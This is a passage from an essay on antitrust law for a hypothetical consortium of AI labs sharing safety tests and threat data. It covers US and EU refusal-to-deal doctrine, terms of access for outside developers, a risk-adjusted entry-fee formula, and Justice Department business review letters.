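The court held that Google could refuse only if it had no template for charging apps and making one would endanger the platform's security or integrity or be technically impossible. Otherwise it had to build the template within a reasonable time. It could ask for payment where appropriate, taking account of the actual cost of the work and its right to a suitable benefit. The Italian court that had referred the case still had to apply these rules to the facts.

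The outcome for the four labs would depend largely on whom they had built the testing tools for. If they had always kept the tools to themselves, a rejected developer would probably still have to show that it could not do without them. If they had offered the tools to outside developers and the test had become dominant, the Android Auto ruling would be a serious threat. For example, if the simulated office network worked only with closed models that run on their developers' servers, an open-weight developer could ask the venture to adapt it, and the members might have to do the work for a fee. This gives a cautious venture some reason never to offer its tools to outsiders.

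After *Trinko*, an American court would be reluctant to make a single company build something new for a rival. It might require more of a joint venture among competitors, but *Trinko* leaves that question open.

The security defense reflects a distinction, similar to the one in American law, between protecting a venture and protecting the public from a rival's product. The labs could refuse to connect a model that might infect their testing network, but only after considering whether they could test it on an isolated copy of the network. Under the ruling, they have no similar defense if they refuse a model because they think it is too dangerous to sell.

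### Public safety as a defense in Europe

European courts have been more open to public-interest arguments in cases about agreements. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice let the Dutch bar association forbid lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The ban restricted competition, but the association could reasonably consider it necessary to keep lawyers independent and loyal to their clients. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider a comparable argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers in 1978.

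*Wouters* may be of limited help to AI labs. The Dutch bar had legal authority to regulate its profession, while the labs would be self-appointed regulators. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a breakaway football league, that the *Wouters* defense is unavailable for agreements whose object is to restrict competition. The defense might still cover a security standard that happened to exclude some developers, but not one designed to exclude them.

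An outsider that wins in Europe usually receives less money than it would in the United States, because European courts award compensation for the actual loss and do not triple it. This makes little difference if the venture's registration already limits damages in the United States. The Commission can, however, fine each company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. A rejected developer can complain to the Commission without paying for a lawsuit, but the Commission can decide not to pursue it.

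## On what terms outsiders would have to be admitted

If a court, or a cautious lawyer advising the four labs in the hypothetical venture, concluded that they must admit rivals, the labs would still have to decide what the rivals get and what they pay. The St. Louis railroads, the Associated Press (AP) and the carmakers had to follow court decrees, but members who act before anyone sues can choose different terms for each of the venture's assets.

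### Membership, paid access or publication

Publication suits most research findings. It costs the members almost no money, and they don't have to vet readers, set a price or admit anyone to a meeting. But they lose their head start, which may have been their reason for funding the work. They could preserve some of it by waiting six months to publish a finding and, in the meantime, selling licenses to developers who don't want to wait. The delay has to fit the pace of the industry. If open-weight models trail the leading ones by about six months, a two-year delay would hurt the developers of open-weight models nearly as much as a refusal to share.

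The members can publish some findings immediately. A method that stops a model from helping to build a weapon attracts few customers, so they give up little by publishing it. They should not publish other findings at all, such as an easy way to remove a model's safeguards.

Paid access suits the testing tools, because an outsider can send in its model and get back a score without seeing the secret questions. The price is easier to defend if members pay it too. Suppose each test costs $60,000 in computing power and staff time, and each year the venture runs 50 tests and spends $2 million improving the questions. It could cover these costs by charging everyone, including members, $100,000 per test. A court could then compare what outsiders and members pay, which it could not do in the Verizon case.

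Confidential threat data is the hardest asset to share with outsiders. The venture cannot publish a jailbreak before developers have fixed it. The records also come from members, who may stop supplying them if others use them without contributing their own. A sensible arrangement would give a developer the data, without a vote in the venture, if it keeps the data safe and reports the attacks it sees. The venture could send short warnings to every developer that has passed a basic security check and reserve the detailed records for those that meet a stricter standard.

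A venture that shares warnings should give them to everyone at the same time. In 2026 Anthropic gave more than forty companies, including Apple, Google and CrowdStrike, exclusive access to its Claude Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Madhavi Singh warned in ProMarket that the partners in this consortium, Project Glasswing, could secure their products before their rivals could. If Anthropic later released the model, the rivals' products might be easier to attack. Singh thought the arrangement might be unlawful per se. That seems unlikely, because fixing weaknesses before attackers find them is a plausible reason to limit access, but her concern about timing applies to any venture that shares warnings.

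A vote matters most if the venture writes a test that every developer has to pass. An outsider with no say in the test will suffer if the members choose questions that favor their own models. Even then, instead of giving every rival a seat on the board, the members could let outsiders comment on drafts and leave the final decision to independent experts.

### Leaks and collusion

The members may object that every developer they admit could leak secrets. Suppose each company that holds the venture's secrets has a 2 percent chance of leaking them in any year, independently of the others. With four companies, the chance of at least one leak is about 8 percent a year, and with twelve it is about 22 percent. But the 22 percent figure applies only if all twelve hold the same secrets. If eight of them receive only test scores and short warnings, they cannot leak an unreleased model or a full attack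 record.

Wider membership may also make collusion easier, since it brings more competitors into the same meetings. Hovenkamp thinks collusion is unlikely in a venture that has many members and is generally open to newcomers, and notes that Visa's 5,500 members could hardly have colluded on credit card terms. That offers little reassurance about an AI venture that grew from four labs to six, which would still be small enough to agree on prices or release dates. A developer that uses the testing service without joining has fewer chances to collude, because it attends no meetings.

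Access can still expose a developer's sensitive information to its competitors. A developer that submits a model for testing before release reveals what it is about to sell. If its fee depends on its revenue, the members may also learn roughly how much it earns. The venture could have its own staff run the tests and an outside accountant collect the fees, and forbid both to pass details to the member labs. Without these safeguards, a developer might reasonably decide not to use the service.

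### What equal terms can allow

Equal terms do not have to be identical. In the St. Louis case, the U.S. Supreme Court required equality "in respect of benefits and burdens", so members can ask newcomers to accept burdens that they bear themselves:

- *Security.* The venture can inspect an applicant's defenses before sharing secrets, if the members pass the same inspection. An applicant that fails should learn what to fix and get another chance.
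- *Confidentiality.* The venture can forbid everyone to pass on attack records or train published models on them, with the same penalties for all.
- *Contributions.* A duty to report every new attack within a day is fair to large and small labs. A duty to report fifty attacks a year would exclude a small lab that sees only ten.
- *Tiers.* A developer can pay less and receive less. But the rules should state what it must do to move up, or the members could keep every rival in the lowest tier.

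The AP decree is a useful model for deciding on applications, though the labs could not copy all of it. They could adopt its rule against considering how admission would affect competition with existing members. But if they also excluded every lab that competes with an applicant from the decision, there might be nobody left to decide. An independent panel would have to decide instead, or at least hear appeals.

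The office-supply case established that antitrust law does not require a venture to give reasons or hold a hearing, but both are easy ways to protect the members. If the criteria are in writing and the panel tells a rejected lab within thirty days which one it failed, the members can later show a court the reason they gave at the time. The lab may also fix the problem instead of suing. Sometimes the panel will have to withhold details, for example if another company has reported the applicant for a leak. An independent reviewer could examine such evidence on the applicant's behalf.

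### An entry fee that pays for risk

Setting a fee is difficult in research because a firm that waits can avoid paying for failures. In this illustrative example, four labs spend $200 million, or $50 million each, on a project with an even chance of success. The project succeeds, and a fifth lab asks to join. At the start, it would have paid an equal fifth of the cost, $40 million, with a 50 percent chance of getting nothing for it. To match the founders' risk, it should now pay $80 million. The general formula is:

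*entry fee = newcomer's share of the cost ÷ chance of success*

A founder pays its share whether or not the project succeeds, while a latecomer pays only after a success. Over many such projects, they pay the same on average if the fee multiplied by the chance of success equals the share. Here, the latecomer's average cost is $80 million × 0.5 = $40 million. After a success, the founders divide the $80 million fee, and each gets back $20 million of the $50 million it spent, for a net cost of $30 million. After a failure, each founder has spent $50 million, so its average cost is also $40 million.

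The founders also paid earlier, so the newcomer should pay interest. If they spent the money two years before it joined, interest at 10 percent a year raises the fee to about $97 million. Even with interest, waiting has an advantage, because a latecomer can decline to join if the finding turns out to be worth less than the fee. But it also has to do without the finding while it waits.

A lab that the members rejected at the start did not choose to wait. The $80 million fee is still reasonable for it, because it would have lost $40 million if it had joined and the project had failed. Charging it more than $80 million plus interest would punish it for the members' refusal.

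Without an entry fee, founders may never start a worthwhile project. *Financing and Access in Cooperatives* (Rey and Tirole, 2007) models a cooperative in which a new group of users arrives in each period and stays for two. Each period's investment produces the technology used in the next. If newcomers pay no more than existing users, the founders bear the whole cost of the first investment but share its benefits. Suppose each investment costs $100 million, and a dollar in the next period is worth 90 cents today. Investing benefits society if each group gains more than about $56 million from using the technology for one period. But founders who cannot charge newcomers extra will start only if that gain is at least $161 million.

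Entry fees can also be too high. In the same model, existing members charge the most that newcomers will pay, which leaves newcomers with no net gain. They all still join because the model assumes they value the technology equally. In reality, a fee that a large lab would accept may keep out a small one. This part of the model also leaves out competition between members, and Rey and Tirole warn that competing members may use access rules as a barrier to entry.

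The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium with 21 participants, charged an entry fee of $150,000 in 1983 and $1 million for newcomers in 1986. If the increase reflected only risk, the formula would imply that the founders had started with a 15 percent chance of success. But the consortium may also have had more to offer after three years of research. A court that knew only the two fees could not tell whether the higher one was fair.

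### When the fee keeps a small lab out

If the finding in the $200 million project were worth $15 million to a small lab, the lab would not pay $80 million for it, even if that fee fairly reflected the founders' risk. But if the cost were divided in proportion to sales, and the lab made only 2 percent of the five companies' combined sales, its share would be $4 million and its fee $8 million.

| Chance of success at the start | Fee for an equal fifth share | Fee for a 2 percent share |
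|---|---|---|
| 75% | $53 million | $5.3 million |
| 50% | $80 million | $8 million |
| 25% | $160 million | $16 million |
| 10% | $400 million | $40 million |

The founders might object that each of them paid $50 million regardless of sales. That objection would be fair from a small founder but weak if all four are very large. Apart from the added competition, the founders gain more from a lab that pays $8 million than from one that stays out. If they insist on $80 million, a court may suspect that they want to keep the lab out.

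Members could also inflate the fee by exaggerating the risk. After a success, they might claim they had given the project only a one in ten chance, which would raise the equal-share fee from $80 million to $400 million. To prevent this, they could record an estimate before work begins. Or they could sell access to a whole research program instead of a single project. If ten projects cost $20 million each and five succeed, a fifth of the $200 million total is $40 million, or $8 million for each success. That price already includes the failures, so nobody has to estimate the odds.

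A small lab may not have $8 million in cash even if the finding is worth more than that, but it could pay in installments. A royalty on each sale would also spread the cost, but it would add to the lab's cost per sale. The lab might then raise its prices, which would benefit the members. A fixed fee based on the previous year's sales largely avoids this problem.

### How a court could supervise the terms

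Judges dislike acting as price regulators, as the Verizon case showed, and the Justice Department has also shown little enthusiasm for licenses on terms set by a court. In her July 2026 speech *The Innovation Dance*, Dina Kallay, a senior official in the department's Antitrust Division, endorsed a government report that criticized such licenses. The report concerned courts and governments that compel companies to license their patents worldwide. It did not address American antitrust remedies, but the department might be similarly reluctant to ask a judge to write a license for AI research.

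Kallay also said that a patent holder's promise to license on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms could protect against the use of market power. If the venture made such a promise for its findings and tools, an outsider might be able to enforce it as a contract, as Lotes tried to do with the promise of free USB licenses.

Hovenkamp considers courts "very bad at balancing" benefits against harms, and thinks they should first look for issues that can decide a case without balancing. A court could apply the same approach to fees. It would find it hard to judge whether $80 million is reasonable, but much easier to check whether the members used the same formula for one another. The court could also make the members propose the terms, as the Supreme Court did in the St. Louis case. If the two sides still disagreed about an amount, an arbitrator could be required to choose one side's final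 offer, which would discourage extreme demands.

Outsiders also need a way to complain. The St. Louis decree let them take disputes over terms to the court, but the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, in *U.S. vs. The Associated Press, et al* (1944), let only the government and the defendants ask for further orders. A newspaper that AP rejected would have had to file its own lawsuit or persuade the government to act. A small AI lab would be much better off with the St. Louis arrangement, especially if it could use the venture's tools during the dispute.

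### Asking the Justice Department first

The members could resolve some of these questions in advance by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter about their plans. The department issued more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026). The program was then inactive until Kallay announced its return in July 2026.

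The Department of Justice requests much of the information an excluded developer would care about. Its *What Is A Business Review?* asks joint ventures to describe what each participant contributes, whether members may compete with the venture, and what limits apply to the information the venture passes to its owners. They must also identify the other companies in the market and any that could enter within a year or two. The labs could also submit their entry-fee formula, security standard and publication delay. Singh suggests a review of Project Glasswing could limit what the partners exchange, how long their exclusive access lasts and what they use the model for.

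A letter would give the members only limited protection. The Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division business review procedure* (2010) covers only proposed conduct, so members who have already rejected a lab cannot get that decision approved. A letter does not apply to companies that did not join in the request, apparently including any lab the venture admits later. The department can refuse to answer. If it answers, it states only its current intention and remains free to sue, although it says it has never brought criminal charges after clearing a plan that the companies had fully disclosed. The letter does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, so a rejected developer could still sue.

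A letter can also become outdated. In 1987 the department cleared Institutional Shareholder Services, a new company that advised investors on how to vote their shares. It withdrew the letter in August 2026, partly because the company had moved into corporate consulting, according to *Justice Department Withdraws Business Review Letter Issued to Proxy Advisory Firm*. An AI venture's letter could become outdated in the same way if the venture got approval to share jailbreaks and later began certifying models.

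Felstead calls a business review "more onerous" than new official guidelines. The members would have to hand over internal documents, including any that discuss whether the venture is legal, and the department could keep them even if the members withdrew the request. For an information exchange, the department also wants samples of what the members will share. It normally puts supporting material in a file that the public can inspect for a year, but the members could ask it to delay releasing working jailbreaks. Outsiders would benefit from access to the membership rules in that file.

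The department aims to answer complete requests from joint ventures within 60 to 90 days, but does not promise to. Morrison Foerster says answers generally took three to six months in the past and could now take longer because the Antitrust Division is short of staff. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) favored business review letters but wished for more confidence in today's antitrust agencies. The labs may have replaced the models they asked about by the time an answer arrives, so they would do better to ask about rules they expect to keep for years, such as the fee formula and the security standard.
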